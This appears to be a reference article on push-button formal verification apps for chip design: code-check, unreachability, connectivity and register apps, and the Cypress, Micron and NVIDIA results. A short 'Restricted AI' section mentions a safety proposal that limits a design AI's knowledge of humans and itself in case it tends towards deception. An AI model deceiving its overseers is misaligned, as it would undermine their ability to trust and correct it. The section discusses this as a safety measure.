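# Push-Button Formal Verification Apps and Automatically Generated Hardware Specifications

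## Formal apps and where their properties come from

A formal app is a software tool that uses mathematical proof to look for one kind of error in a chip design, and that generates the statements to be proved. In general-purpose formal verification, an engineer writes those statements by hand in a specialised language. An app derives them from the design's code, from a table such as a list of connections, or from an earlier version of the same design. The main vendors are Cadence and Synopsys, both American, and Germany's Siemens, which entered the business in 2017 by buying the American firm Mentor Graphics.

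### Circuits, clocks and properties

Engineers design digital chips by writing code in Verilog (now extended as SystemVerilog) or VHDL. They mostly write at the register-transfer level (RTL), where the code defines the next values of the circuit's storage elements for each clock cycle. Software then turns the RTL into gates and wires.

Much of that storage consists of flip-flops, which hold one bit each. A flip-flop copies its input at the clock edge, usually the moment when the clock signal rises from 0 to 1, and keeps the value until the next edge. Between edges, logic gates compute new inputs from the flip-flops' current contents and external signals. A flip-flop may hold either value at power-on, so designers add a reset signal that sets most flip-flops to a known value. The contents of all the flip-flops at one moment are the circuit's state, so a circuit with *n* flip-flops has up to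 2ⁿ states.

A property is a precise statement about a circuit's behaviour that a tool can try to prove or refute. When an engineer expects the property always to hold, and records it as such, it becomes an assertion. The documentation of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, gives this short example in SystemVerilog:

`req |-> ##2 ack`

The property requires the acknowledge signal to be high exactly two clock cycles after any cycle in which the request signal is high. The arrow separates the trigger from the consequence, and `##2` sets the two-cycle delay. The complete assertion also names a clock, which defines the cycle, and a reset, during which the tool suspends the check.

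The property allows an acknowledgement at other times, so a circuit with `ack` wired permanently to 1 satisfies it. To exclude that circuit, an engineer has to write a second property.

### Simulation and proof

Most chip testing is simulation, in which a program feeds inputs to a model of the circuit and compares the outputs with expected ones. *Introduction to ASIC Formal Verification* (Peters, 2026) describes the usual form, in which the inputs are random and confidence grows with the number tried. Simulation cannot provide certainty for a large circuit. Even a circuit with no memory and two 32-bit inputs has 2⁶⁴ input combinations, which would take about 585 years to simulate at a billion per second.

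A formal tool lets every input be 0 or 1 in every cycle and searches all the resulting behaviours, so it needs no test inputs. The smallest circuit that satisfies the example property has two flip-flops in a row, with the first copying `req`, the second copying the first, and `ack` connected to the second. After reset, both hold 0. From that state, the tool finds the states the circuit can enter for each value of `req`, then repeats this from each new state. Two steps reach all four states. The third adds none, so the search is complete, and if the tool has found no violation by then, none can occur in any later cycle.

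Real designs have far too many states to list one at a time. Tools therefore describe sets of states by logical formulas and pass the formulas to a solver. Let I describe the state after reset, T a legal step from one state to the next, and P the property. To look for a violation at depth *k*, the tool asks the solver to satisfy

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬P(sₖ)

Any solution is a sequence of states that starts at reset and ends in a violation. If no solution exists for any depth up to *k*, the property holds for *k* cycles but may fail later. A full proof commonly uses induction, which shows that P holds after reset and that every step from a state where P holds leads to another where it holds. Some true properties can't be proved by this plain form of induction, so the tool or its user has to find a stronger statement that implies P and can be proved this way.

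### What the tool can report

The tool reports the example property as *proved* for the two-flip-flop circuit. If a designer adds an input called `busy` that blocks the acknowledgement, the property *fails*, and the tool supplies a counterexample, a sequence of inputs shown as a waveform. In this waveform, `req` is high in cycle 0, `busy` is high in cycle 2, and `ack` is low when it should be high. An engineer can replay the counterexample in a simulator.

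A result is *inconclusive* when the tool reaches its time or depth limit without finding a proof or a violation. Long counters are a common cause. If `ack` fails to arrive only when a 32-bit counter wraps round, the first violation is more than four billion cycles from reset, and a search that moves forward cycle by cycle will not reach it. Experts can handle such cases by, for example, replacing the counter with a simpler model that can jump ahead.

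A *vacuous* result looks like a proof but carries no information, because the property is true only when its trigger never occurs. For example, a property that requires an acknowledgement after every `req` is vacuously true if `req` can never go high. Siemens' 2017 article *Formal Tech Tip* traces the problem to triggers that contradict themselves, assumptions that rule the trigger out, and mismatches between specification and design. In its example of a mismatch, an engineer writes properties for a traffic light that goes straight from red to green, but a colleague has supplied the code for a European controller that shows yellow in between, so the tool marks the properties vacuous. Modern tools flag most vacuous results automatically.

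Engineers also use formal tools to check whether something *can* happen. A cover point is a line, branch, state or signal change that tests are expected to exercise. For each cover point, the tool either finds inputs that reach it (*covered*) or proves that none do (*uncoverable*, or unreachable). Terms vary slightly between vendors; Cadence, for example, also uses "explored" for inconclusive checks.

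### Constraints and black boxes

If a block's inputs are unconstrained, the tool will consider input behaviour that the rest of the chip never produces and report failures that don't matter. The engineer therefore adds constraints, which are assumptions that limit the inputs or states under consideration. For example, the constraint "`busy` is never high" turns the failure above back into a proof, but that proof depends on the assumption being right. A Cadence article on judging formal results states that a proven check cannot fail on the behaviours that the constraints allow. The proof does not cover other behaviours, so a constraint that is slightly too strong can hide a bug without any visible sign.

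Constraints can also let one property replace many. OpenTitan's interrupt controller has many interrupt sources that should all behave alike. Instead of copying an assertion for each source, the engineers write it once for a source number that the tool may choose. Two constraints keep the number within the valid range and stop it from changing during the run. Because the tool may choose any valid number, a proof of the assertion covers every source.

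A black box is a block whose internal logic the tool ignores, so its outputs can take any value at any time. Engineers use black boxes to make a design small enough for the solver to handle. Unlike a constraint, a black box adds behaviors for the tool to consider. These include everything the real block could do, so a proof also holds for the complete design, but a failure may be a false alarm that the real block would never cause. OpenTitan also uses black boxes to check security alerts. Its security blocks keep duplicate counters that should always agree, and an alert must fire if they do not. The counters never disagree in a fault-free circuit, so the assertion that checks the alert is never triggered. Making the counter block a black box lets the tool raise the block's error signal and check that the alert always follows.

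### How the apps arose

Formal verification of hardware began as work for specialists at large companies. *Democratization of Formal Verification with Collective Intelligence* (Hanna, 2015), a talk by Cadence's head of formal research and development, cites Intel, which used it instead of testing for the execution engine of the Core i7 processor, and IBM, which used it for floating-point units. According to the talk, new users still needed experts to teach them how to turn a specification into properties, develop proper constraints, and manage complexity. For one narrow class of problem, an app turns the specification into properties and develops some of the constraints.

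The best-known survey of the early market is *16 Formal Apps that make Formal easy for us non-Formal engineers* (Hogan, 2016), a letter on DeepChip, a website where chip engineers discuss design tools. According to Hogan, the first vendor to offer a formal app was Real Intent, which had started with ordinary property checking and in 2007 announced a checker for signals that cross between parts of a chip running on different clocks. Jasper Design Automation then popularized the word "app". A presentation on Jasper's technology (Jobstmann, 2012) already lists connectivity, register and X-propagation verification as separate packages. In October 2012, Mentor Graphics launched two tools for engineers without formal training, AutoCheck for coding errors and CoverCheck for unreachable code. Cadence bought Jasper in 2014, merged its own formal technology into Jasper's in 2015, and added Superlint,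 an app for coding errors, in 2017.

The last of Hogan's sixteen categories is a marketplace for third-party apps, which leaves fifteen categories of actual apps. Several of these require substantial input from the user. The data transport app, for example, needs rules for how data should move through the chip, and the security app needs a list of the secret registers. Hogan also claims large time savings, such as one to two hours for a register check that takes weeks by hand. These figures are best read as a vendor's estimates, because Hogan signed the letter as a board member of OneSpin, which sells formal tools, and gives no measurements to support them. Hogan does acknowledge that apps for power switching were in limited use because runs on large designs took weeks or months.

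### Current products

All three vendors offer products for the same five jobs. The table lists the products for each job and what the user supplies besides the RTL and its clock and reset. X is the value a simulator uses for a signal whose value it cannot determine. In silicon, that signal would be 0 or 1.

| Job | Further input | Cadence Jasper | Synopsys VC Formal | Siemens Questa One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
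| Automatic code checks | None | Superlint | Automatic Extracted Properties (AEP) | Questa Inspect |
| Unreachable code | Coverage results from simulation | Coverage Unreachability (UNR) | Formal Coverage Analyzer (FCA) | Questa Increase Coverage |
| X-propagation | Initialisation sequence | X-Propagation Verification (XPROP) | Formal X-Propagation Verification (FXP) | Questa Check X |
| Connectivity | Connection table | Connectivity Verification (CONN) | Connectivity Checking (CC) | Questa Check Connect |
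| Registers | Register map | Control and Status Register (CSR) | Formal Register Verification (FRV) | Questa Check Register |

The Cadence names come from the list in Cadence's *Jasper RTL Apps* as of mid-2024. Cadence (2026) still uses the family name Jasper in its announcements. The Siemens names are newer than much of the literature, which has AutoCheck in the role of Questa Inspect and CoverCheck in the role of Questa Increase Coverage.

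Vendors market these apps as requiring little expertise. Siemens' *Questa Check Register* says that the app reads the RTL and a register description, creates the assertions and verifies them, and that users need no knowledge of formal methods or property languages. This fairly describes how the properties are created, but it leaves out the effort of interpreting the results and who wrote the register description.

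### Three sources of properties

To produce a property, an app needs a source that defines correct behavior. Siemens' *Questa Formal Verification* says properties can come from automatic analysis of the RTL or from a high-level specification of what the designers intended. Some products instead use another version of the design. The request-and-acknowledge circuit shows how much the choice of source matters. Suppose the acknowledgement should arrive after two cycles, but the designer has mistakenly built a circuit that takes three.

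Tools for automatic code checks apply fixed rules to the text of the design. The vendor writes a rule once, for example that an index must stay inside its array, and the tool turns it into a property wherever the code contains an array. In Hogan's example, an array has 47 elements but its index variable can hold larger numbers, so the app generates the property that the index never leaves the array and tries to prove it. Apps for unreachable code and X-propagation also work from rules, roughly that every line should be able to run and that no unknown value should spread to where it does harm. These rules suit almost any design because they don't depend on what a particular design is meant to do. For the same reason, they miss the late acknowledgement, since code that takes three cycles to acknowledge is valid and nothing in the RTL indicates that it should take two.

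Connectivity and register apps start from a table that people wrote. A row that joins `req` to `ack` with a delay of two cycles has the same content as the assertion quoted earlier, and an app that translates the row into a property will catch the error. A person supplies the knowledge of what the chip should do, and the app only saves them from learning a property language. The table can express only what fits in its columns. It must also be written independently of the RTL, because an engineer who copies the delay from the RTL will enter three cycles, and the check will pass despite the error. Ready-made property libraries for standard buses, such as OpenTitan's checker for the TileLink protocol, are also written by people, but for everyone who uses the standard.

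The last option is to use an existing design as the definition of correct behavior. Equivalence checkers such as VC Formal's SEQ compare a circuit before and after a change that should not alter its function, such as switching off the clock to idle parts to save power. Cadence's *Jasper CONN App* can extract a connection table from a trusted ("golden") version of the RTL and check a later revision against it. The three-cycle version fails if the old circuit answered in two cycles, but passes if the old circuit had the same mistake. In that case, an engineer who corrects the delay will see the correction reported as an error. Apps that derive assertions from recorded simulations have the same problem, and Hogan warns that if the design or the simulation is wrong, the generated assertions may be wrong as well.

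### Restricted AI

The source of the properties also matters for a proposal in AI safety. A restricted AI works in one technical domain, such as circuit design, and its builders keep it from modelling humans or itself so that it has less knowledge to use if it ever tends towards deception. Such a system cannot easily take its tasks in English, because working out what an engineer meant by a loosely worded request requires a model of the engineer. Grading its work by human approval is also awkward, since a system trained to please a judge learns about the judge. A property in a formal language avoids both difficulties because its meaning is fixed and a program can decide whether a circuit satisfies it. Somebody still has to write the property, however, and few people can. Synopsys' *Bridging The Gap A Practical Roadmap to Formal Verification for DV Engineers* (2025) puts the need for strong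 expertise in formal methods and assertion writing first among the obstacles to adoption. Generated properties could supply tasks without those experts, to the extent that the rules, tables and older designs behind them contain requirements worth setting as tasks.

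## Checking code for errors without a specification

The apps for automatic code checks are Cadence's Superlint, Synopsys' AEP and Siemens' Questa Inspect, which most of the literature still calls AutoCheck. Each turns its vendor's rules about common coding errors into properties of the design being checked.

The apps grew out of linters, programs that read source code and warn about suspicious patterns. *Choosing the Right Superlinting Technology for Early RTL Code Signoff*, a 2017 Cadence white paper by Hardee, lists what traditional linters check, including naming conventions, coding style, code that can't be turned into hardware, and code that may behave differently in simulation and in silicon. Linters make these checks without working out which states the circuit can enter. They can detect that an index is wide enough to point outside its array, but not whether it ever will. Superlint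 runs the traditional checks and adds formal ones for questions that depend on which states the circuit can enter.

### An array of 47 elements

The array example from Hogan shows the difference. In SystemVerilog, such a design might look like this:

```
logic [7:0] mem [0:46];
logic [5:0] idx;

always_ff @(posedge clk)
  if (rst)       idx <= 0;
  else if (step) idx <= (idx == 46) ? 0 : idx + 1;

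assign data = mem[idx];
```

The elements are numbered 0 to 46. Five bits only reach 31, so the index needs six, which can hold any number up to 63. Seventeen of the possible values therefore point outside the array, and a linter that compares the two sizes will flag the last line.

A formal app finds the same line but generates a property from it:

`assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst) idx < 47);`

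The proof is by induction. The index is 0 after reset, and if it is at most 46, its next value is too. The app proves the property and reports no error.

Now suppose the designer compares `idx` with 47 instead of 46, an easy mistake with an array of 47 elements. (Hogan's letter makes a similar slip when it describes the error as the index going above 47, although 47 is already out of range.) The linter gives the same warning as before, so the warning doesn't distinguish the correct version from the faulty one. The formal app reports a failure and supplies a waveform that starts at reset and holds `step` high for 47 cycles, after which `idx` is 47.

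Simulation can miss an out-of-range array index. OneSpin's *Operational checks for standard coding problems* explains that a VHDL simulator must stop with a fatal error when this happens, while a Verilog simulator produces an X and continues. A Verilog test therefore catches the error only if it drives the index out of range and carries the X to an output that it compares with an expected value. The silicon may behave differently from the simulation, because Verilog does not define which value the gates should return.

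It is less clear whether an array access is an error when the index comes from outside the block. Smith's training slides, *What Can Formal Do For Me?* (2023), show three accesses to a four-element array. The first uses an 8-bit address directly, and its generated property, `write |-> address < 4`, fails. The second shifts the address right by six places, which leaves a number from 0 to 3, so its property always holds. The third uses an index called `k` that the code shown does not limit. Its property holds only if the engineer adds a constraint that `k` stays between 0 and 3, and the app can't check whether the rest of the chip keeps `k` in that range.

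### Rules for other constructs

An addition triggers the rule for arithmetic overflow. Smith's example adds an 8-bit address to a 4-bit sum and stores the result back in the sum. The generated property requires `sum + address < 16` in every cycle outside reset. When the property fails, the hardware drops the upper bits, so 9 + 8 gives 1. Dropping them may be a serious error when tracking free memory, but it is correct in a counter that should return to 0 after 15.

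The bus contention rule applies to wires with more than one driver. Each block on a shared bus has an enable signal that connects it to the wire. For two blocks, the property is `!(en_a && en_b)`, meaning that the two enables are never high at the same time. If both are high and the blocks drive opposite values, the simulator shows an X, and on the chip the two drivers work against each other. A bus can also float if no block drives it. *[Glean] VC Formal Apps* (2021), a summary of Synopsys' products, lists AEP checks for both conditions.

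Case statements, which select one of several branches, need a rule because designers can attach promises to them. With `full_case`, the designer promises that at least one branch will always match. With `parallel_case`, the designer promises that no two branches will match at once. The synthesis tool, which turns RTL into gates, uses these promises to build smaller and faster logic, but as OneSpin points out, the simulator ignores them. If two branches do match, the simulator runs the first one, while the gates may combine the effects of both. The newer SystemVerilog keyword `unique` covers both promises and requires the simulator to warn when one is broken, but only if a test triggers the violation. For a statement with two branches selected by the signals `c1` and `c2`, Smith gives the generated properties as `c1 | c2` for `full_case` and `!(c1 & c2)` for `parallel_case`.

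A state machine is a part of the circuit that moves between named stages, such as IDLE, LOAD and WAIT. It is in deadlock if it enters a state that it can never leave, and in livelock if it circles for ever within a group of states and can never get out. To find a deadlock in WAIT, a tool can look for inputs that reach the state and then try to prove

`state == WAIT |=> state == WAIT`

where `|=>` refers to the next cycle. Here a successful proof is bad news, since it means that the machine stays in WAIT whatever the inputs do. For livelock, the tool can do the same with a group of states in place of WAIT. A linter can spot a state for which the designer wrote no exit. The formal check also catches an exit whose condition never comes true, for example when the machine leaves WAIT at a count of 12 but the counter restarts after 11.

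### Why the rules need no statement of purpose

An app with these rules can find a real fault without information about the design's purpose, because parts of the code should be consistent with each other. The declaration of `mem` gives the array 47 elements, and the logic for `idx` determines which elements the circuit will request. If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, whatever the array holds. Similarly, a designer who writes `unique` makes a claim about signals that other lines of code control. The right repair might be to limit the index or to enlarge the array, but the app can't determine which, and only someone who knows the design's purpose can choose.

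Some rules also flag RTL whose simulation can differ from the gates. This is a fault under any specification, because engineers test the simulation and can no longer rely on a passed test to predict how the chip will behave.

The case is weaker for overflow and deadlock, because those rules express only what designers usually want. A security block may be designed to lock up after an attack and stay locked until reset, and the deadlock rule will flag it. The rule can still be worth running, as one user quoted in DeepChip's *Real Intent's AutoFormal *formal* linting makes Best of 2019 #3d* (2020) reports that this kind of check found critical deadlocks in the team's state machine.

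Verification Academy's *Formal Apps Take the Bias Out of Functional Verification*, a Siemens article, adds that engineers tend to overlook places in their own work that may contain bugs. A designer who is sure that the index stops at 46 is unlikely to write a test for 47, but the app checks every array regardless of how confident the designer is. The article goes too far when it calls the result an unbiased audit, because the same designer may later add a constraint or dismiss a finding because of the same mistaken belief.

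### From compilation to waivers

The engineer first compiles the RTL, which the app converts into a network of gates and flip-flops, and then defines the clocks and resets. Real Intent's AutoFormal, a competitor to the three products above, generates these definitions automatically and writes them to a file for review. One of DeepChip's users needed about a day to set up the first design, including installation, and an hour for the next. The search starts from the state after reset, so if the tool does not recognise a reset signal, flip-flops may start with any value, and the app can report violations that begin in states the chip never enters.

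Next, the engineer chooses which rules to apply and may turn parts of the design into black boxes to shorten the run. The app generates the properties and tries to prove them. According to Hardee, Superlint can also export the properties as ordinary SystemVerilog assertions, so a team can keep checking them in simulation.

The engineer then has to sort the findings. AutoFormal separates root causes from the secondary violations that follow from them. It also separates out duplicates caused by repeated copies of a block, and structural problems that a plain linter could have found. For each root cause, the engineer corrects the RTL, adds a missing constraint, or records a waiver, a decision to accept the violation. The tool filters out waived findings in later runs.

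Hardee suggests waiving a violation if it has no consequence for the intended implementation, and recommends carrying each block's waivers over to the complete chip to reduce noise. These two pieces of advice can conflict because chipmakers use the same block in many chips. Suppose a team waives an array violation because the neighbouring block never sends an index above 46. If another team reuses the block beside a neighbour that sends 50, the violation becomes real, but the old waiver hides it. A constraint avoids this problem if the second team turns it into an assertion on the neighbour's output, because the tool will then report the 50.

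### The Cypress study

The most detailed public account of such a run comes from the American chipmaker Cypress Semiconductor. *Using Formal Applications to Create Pristine IPs*, by Burns, Crutchfield and colleagues, describes how a team with no expertise in formal verification adopted four of Mentor Graphics' apps. (IP, short for intellectual property, is the industry's term for a reusable block.) The paper is undated, but the work probably dates from the mid-2010s, because AutoCheck appeared around 2013 and the paper treats Mentor as an independent company, which it was until 2017.

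Cypress had to verify its blocks in many configurations, and simulation was too slow to cover them all. The team added the apps to its existing in-house system for compiling designs, launching simulations and collecting results, so that an engineer could start AutoCheck with one extra option. According to slides by Burns and colleagues, the team wanted this because designers did little testing before they handed over a block, and the verification team kept finding simple faults. These included state machines that locked up, wires with competing drivers, and combinational loops, in which a chain of gates feeds its own input with no flip-flop in between. The slides attribute repeated cycles between release and verification to these faults.

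The team ran AutoCheck on a block that resembles a programmable logic device, with islands of configurable logic joined by configurable wiring. AutoCheck made 424,866 evaluations, each applying one rule at one place, and reported 11,017 findings. According to the paper, the run took about 72 minutes and used 8 GB of memory, while the slides give about 30 minutes for the same findings.

| Rule | Evaluations | Findings |
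|---|---:|---:|
| Initial value unresolved | 9,067 | 9,067 |
| Unreachable block of code | 8,680 | 1,690 |
| Unused declaration, logic or port | 50,828 | 138 |
| Combinational loop | 32,806 | 114 |
| Bus with several drivers, no driver or conflicting values | 6 | 6 |
| Reachable assignment of X | 11 | 2 |
| Array index out of range | 489 | 0 |
| State-machine deadlock or livelock | 776 | 0 |
| All other active rules | 322,203 | 0 |

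Burns and colleagues report that the run revealed no major issue the team did not already understand, which they attribute to the block being already proven. They saw room to improve the code in the areas AutoCheck flagged, and Cypress planned to use the app on all future projects.

The unresolved initial values make up 82% of the findings. The rule that reports them checks for flip-flops that still hold an unknown value after initialisation, and it failed everywhere AutoCheck applied it. In a working block, a result this uniform is more likely to have a shared cause, such as a reset sequence that the tool did not apply, than to come from thousands of separate mistakes. The paper does not discuss the cause. The configurable wiring may explain some of the other findings. Certain settings can connect a signal back to itself or join two drivers, and the tool has to include those settings in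 its analysis unless the engineer rules them out.

The zeros in the table also don't prove that the design has no violations. AutoCheck's summary has no column for inconclusive results, so a zero means only that the tool found none. When the team ran Mentor's app for unreachable code on what appears to be the same design, the app left 384 of 388 machine states undecided. The team had also switched off seven rules, including both rules for arithmetic overflow, and the block contained no case statements for the full-case and parallel-case rules to check.

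### How many findings are faults

The run at Cypress produced far more findings than faults. It took little more than an hour, but an engineer who spent one minute on each of the 11,017 findings would need 184 hours, or more than four working weeks, to review them. The summary shows no waivers, so the next run would have produced the same list.

The app could still be useful on new code. Earlier testing had removed most of the faults from this block, so even a perfect tool could have found few. Measuring the yield properly would require running the app on freshly written code and counting how many findings led to a correction, which Burns and colleagues did not do. The share of evaluations that produced a finding, 2.6%, is not a substitute because many evaluations are trivial, including 96,074 that look for clock signals in the design's data logic.

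Vendors mean different things when they say that their tools produce few unnecessary alerts. OneSpin claims that formal checks are more likely than lint to report actual errors, and Hogan estimates that they reduce follow-up work by a factor of up to ten. Both compare formal apps with linters, and the 47-element array shows how the saving arises. Hardee instead compares Superlint with rival products, which Hardee says repeat alerts after an engineer has resolved them. This claim is about how well a tool retains waivers, and Hardee gives no figures for it.

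DeepChip reports a signal-to-noise ratio of 60% for early formal linters, including AutoCheck. For 2019, it reports 80% to 97% for AutoFormal and 40% to 80% for the group containing Superlint and AutoCheck. The figures come from anonymous users who all favour AutoFormal, and DeepChip does not define "signal". The term can hardly mean faults that need correcting, because a rate of 60% would then imply more than 6,000 such faults in Cypress' proven block.

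In one user's example, the improvement came from grouping violations by cause. AutoFormal and a rival tool found the same ten violations, but the rival listed ten errors, while AutoFormal listed one error and nine secondary warnings. The engineer could therefore start with the violation that caused the rest, although AutoFormal had not avoided any false alarms. Another user estimates that this grouping cuts the work of analysing results by 50% to 80%. It would help a great deal with a list like Cypress', where one correction to the set-up might have removed more than 9,000 findings.

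## Finding code that can never run

One of AutoCheck's rules at Cypress reported blocks of code that could never run. The vendors also sell separate apps for this problem, because unreachable code distorts test coverage, the main measure of how thoroughly a team has tested a chip. Test coverage is the share of a design's cover points that the tests have exercised.

### What coverage measures

The simulator creates most cover points automatically from the RTL. A conference tutorial, Mentor Graphics' *Expediting the Code Coverage Closure Using Static Formal Techniques* (2015), describes the main types. Statement coverage counts the statements that have run, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each `if` or `case`. Toggle coverage requires every bit to change from 0 to 1 and back. State-machine coverage counts states and the transitions between them. Condition and expression coverage apply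 to formulas such as `A && B` and require tests in which each input takes both values.

Full code coverage means only that the tests ran all the code. Eslinger, Hupcey and Tusinschi, in *How to Avoid the Pitfalls of Mixing Formal and Simulation Coverage*, give the example of a state machine that should stay in one of its states for at most three cycles. The tests reach 100% code coverage but miss that the machine exceeds this limit, because nobody wrote a check for it.

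Gaps in coverage are more informative, since any of them could be an untested feature. Micron and Microsoft, whose engineers contributed to the Mentor tutorial, both require 100% code coverage before they release a design. For every gap, someone has to write a test or justify a waiver. The tutorial cites a customer that in 2011 spent 270 person-weeks analysing waivers for one design and another 180 writing the missing tests. Some of this effort goes into cover points that no test can reach. More simulation doesn't help identify them, because repeatedly failing to reach a point doesn't prove that it is unreachable.

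### Witness, proof or no answer

An unreachability app turns each cover point into a formal question: can any legal sequence of inputs reach it? The solver uses the earlier formula for finding a violation, with the condition for hitting the point in place of ¬P. The following code keeps track of a buffer with room for eight entries:

```
parameter DEPTH = 8;
logic [3:0] count;

assign empty = (count == 0);
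assign full  = (count == DEPTH);

always_ff @(posedge clk)
  if (rst)                         count <= 0;
  else if (push && !pop && !full)  count <= count + 1;
  else if (pop && !push && !empty) count <= count - 1;

always_comb
  if (full && empty)             status = OFF;
  else if (full && push && !pop) status = OVERFLOW;
  else                           status = OK;
```

For the OVERFLOW line, the app finds a *witness*, a waveform that reaches the cover point. In this waveform, `push` stays high and `pop` stays low for nine cycles after reset. The first eight cycles fill the buffer and the ninth overflows it. An engineer can turn the witness into a simulation test. *Efficient Coverage Optimization with Formal-Guided Testcase Generation in UVM Verification* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies such formal guidance to processor tests.

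The OFF line can run only if `full` and `empty` are both true, which would require `count` to equal 8 and 0 at the same time. This is impossible, so the app proves the line *unreachable* and writes it to an exclusion file, and the simulator stops counting it.

If the buffer had room for a million entries, the app would probably report OVERFLOW as *inconclusive* because of the long counter. It may still prove that the line can't be reached in, say, the first 200 cycles, but that proof doesn't justify excluding the line.

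Excluding unreachable code raises the coverage score without any new tests. In Mentor's tutorial, the tests for one file of a PCI bus controller ran 93 of 98 statements, or 94.8%. The app proved the other five unreachable, and excluding them changed the score to 93 out of 93.

### Before or after simulation

The app can analyse every cover point before any tests exist, or read the simulator's coverage database and analyse only the points that the tests missed. The second approach is usually much faster and loses little, because a test that hits a point has already shown that the point is reachable. Burns and colleagues prefer the second approach when tests are available, and recommend the early run when there are few, so that engineers don't write tests for dead code. They also describe reusing the exclusions from an earlier run, which saves time but is safe only while the RTL stays the same,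 since an edit can make unreachable code reachable.

Advice varies on when to run these apps. Cadence's *Jasper UNR App* recommends running the app when new tests stop adding much coverage, typically between 70% and 95%. *Leveraging Jasper UNR App for Code Coverage Signoff* (Khera, 2022) puts that point at 50% to 80%. The chipmaker Microsemi waited until it had merged the coverage from all its tests of a PCI Express block. According to its engineering manager's slides in the Mentor tutorial, the run took three hours and saved about three weeks of analysis. The design team still reviewed the exclusions before accepting them.

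If the code is dead because of a bug, an early run can expose the bug before the verification team builds anything on top of it.

### The Cypress run

Cypress ran Mentor's CoverCheck app on one of its reusable blocks without supplying any tests. The app analysed 294,031 items in 3,619 seconds (about an hour) and used about 12 GB of memory.

| Coverage type | Items | Witness | Unreachable | Inconclusive | Share inconclusive |
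|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Branch | 96,525 | 82,998 | 8,489 | 5,038 | 5% |
| Statement | 91,522 | 80,343 | 7,577 | 3,602 | 4% |
| Toggle | 72,074 | 58,715 | 178 | 13,181 | 18% |
| Expression | 31,714 | 14,991 | 1,517 | 15,206 | 48% |
| State machine | 1,114 | 10 | 0 | 1,104 | 99% |
| Condition | 1,082 | 400 | 22 | 660 | 61% |
| Total | 294,031 | 237,457 | 17,783 | 38,791 | 13% |

The app found witnesses for 80.8% of the items, proved 6.0% unreachable and left 13.2% undecided. It did worst on state machines, where it settled only 10 of 1,114 items. Burns and colleagues don't explain why, but the later states of a machine may be many cycles from reset or depend on settings that software has to load first. Expressions and toggles together made up almost three quarters of the undecided items. Ordinary simulation tests would probably have hit many of these, leaving fewer undecided.

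The 17,783 unreachable items come from far fewer causes, because a dead branch that contains three statements, for example, counts as four items. Branches and statements make up 90% of the total. Burns and colleagues estimate that finding the items by hand would have taken several weeks of repeated simulation. They don't report how many turned out to be bugs, or whether anyone reviewed the list. In their slides, they list CoverCheck among the apps that needed more investigation and improvement before Cypress could fit them into its normal process.

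Micron's results, also in the Mentor tutorial, show that the undecided share can be much lower. On a design with 2,258 items, CoverCheck proved 347 unreachable (15%) and left 51 undecided (2%), none of them in state machines. Micron's earlier analysis had missed all 347. The company estimated a saving of 87 hours, assuming 15 minutes of manual review for each unreachable item, but it would save that much only if nobody reviewed the app's exclusions.

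### Designs with millions of cover points

More recent figures come from much larger designs. *Reducing Manual Effort and Achieving Better Chip Verification Coverage* (Reddy, 2024), a Synopsys article, summarises an NVIDIA presentation on three generations of related chips with more than 100 million cover points. Of the techniques NVIDIA tried, unreachability analysis brought the largest improvement, raising coverage scores by 10% to 20%. Microsoft had earlier reported a rise from 87% to 97%. These gains come from removing unreachable targets from the list, so they reflect work avoided rather than tests exercising more of the chip.

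On large designs, the app can report more unreachable items than designers can review. SemiWiki, a semiconductor news site, reports a talk by Luv Sampat of Qualcomm about signal processors whose larger configurations have over 200 million cover points. The app may classify millions of these as unreachable. Engineers then write blanket exceptions for whole groups, which weakens the analysis.

Qualcomm and Synopsys responded with Auto-Scale, a method that splits the cover points into smaller tasks because the formal model of a large block is too big to solve at once. Each task includes only the logic that can affect its points. The rest of the design can't change the answer, so the proofs remain valid. In a test with more than 50 million cover points, the number left uncovered fell from 2.4 million to 900,000. Qualcomm's engineers had rejected the standard method's results as too noisy, but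 accepted these. In a smaller test, state-machine coverage rose from 55% to 99%, which Sampat attributed to analysing the state-machine logic in one run instead of several.

### Constraints that are too tight

Proofs of unreachability also depend on the constraints. Suppose an engineer assumes that the neighbouring block never pushes to a full buffer, and adds the constraint `!(full && push)`. The app will now prove the OVERFLOW line unreachable and exclude it. If the neighbour actually reads `full` one cycle late, it will sometimes push to a full buffer and the OVERFLOW line will run, but the team will have stopped looking for a test that reaches it.

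*Discover Over Constraints by Leveraging Formal Tool* lists several sources of such constraints in random simulation. Some are left over from an older specification. Engineers add others temporarily while a design is unstable, or write them for one test scenario and put them in a shared file by mistake. Constraints for formal tools can be too tight for the same reasons, and the cover points can help catch them. If the app classifies a point as unreachable but a legal test has hit it, at least one constraint is too tight. This contradiction won't appear if the app analyses only unhit points.

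Running the app without constraints avoids the problem, because a line that no input can reach stays unreachable under any constraint. Micron's 347 items are of this kind. Adding constraints can lengthen the list, and a team can compare the two lists to see which exclusions depend on its assumptions.

Loose constraints cause the opposite error. Engineers at Rockwell Automation used a formal tool to look for a way to reach two conditions that their tests had missed. The tool found one, but its waveform violated the bus protocol, so it didn't show that the real chip could get there.

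### One setting at a time

Designers write reusable blocks with parameters, such as `DEPTH` in the buffer, and each chip that uses a block sets its own values. CoverCheck fixed the parameters at the start of each run and used their default values unless the engineer supplied others. This was a serious limitation for Cypress, which wanted exclusions that held for every legal setting.

The buffer shows why it is difficult to combine the results of separate runs. At a depth of 8, the OFF line is unreachable. Designers might set the depth to 0 for a chip that doesn't need the buffer. The count then stays at 0, which makes the buffer both full and empty, so `status` is always OFF and the OVERFLOW and OK lines are unreachable. Excluding every line that is unreachable in at least one setting would remove all three from the coverage score, including lines that do run. Excluding only lines that are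 unreachable in both settings would remove none, and each setting would keep gaps that no test can fill. Burns and colleagues reject both methods for this reason in their slides and propose analyzing each configuration separately. Until Mentor could automate this, Cypress ran the app with the values that a particular chip would use.

Broadcom later took a similar approach for a configurable processor core. Khera reports that its engineers analysed six configurations separately with Cadence's app, and each run took less than an hour. Six runs are manageable, but a block with ten independent on-off parameters would need 1,024 to cover every configuration.

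The same problem occurs within a single chip. NVIDIA's designs contain many copies of the same block, each with different inputs tied permanently to 0 or 1. Each copy therefore has its own dead logic and needs its own exclusions. Synopsys' app generates these exclusions automatically.

### Bug, leftover or intended

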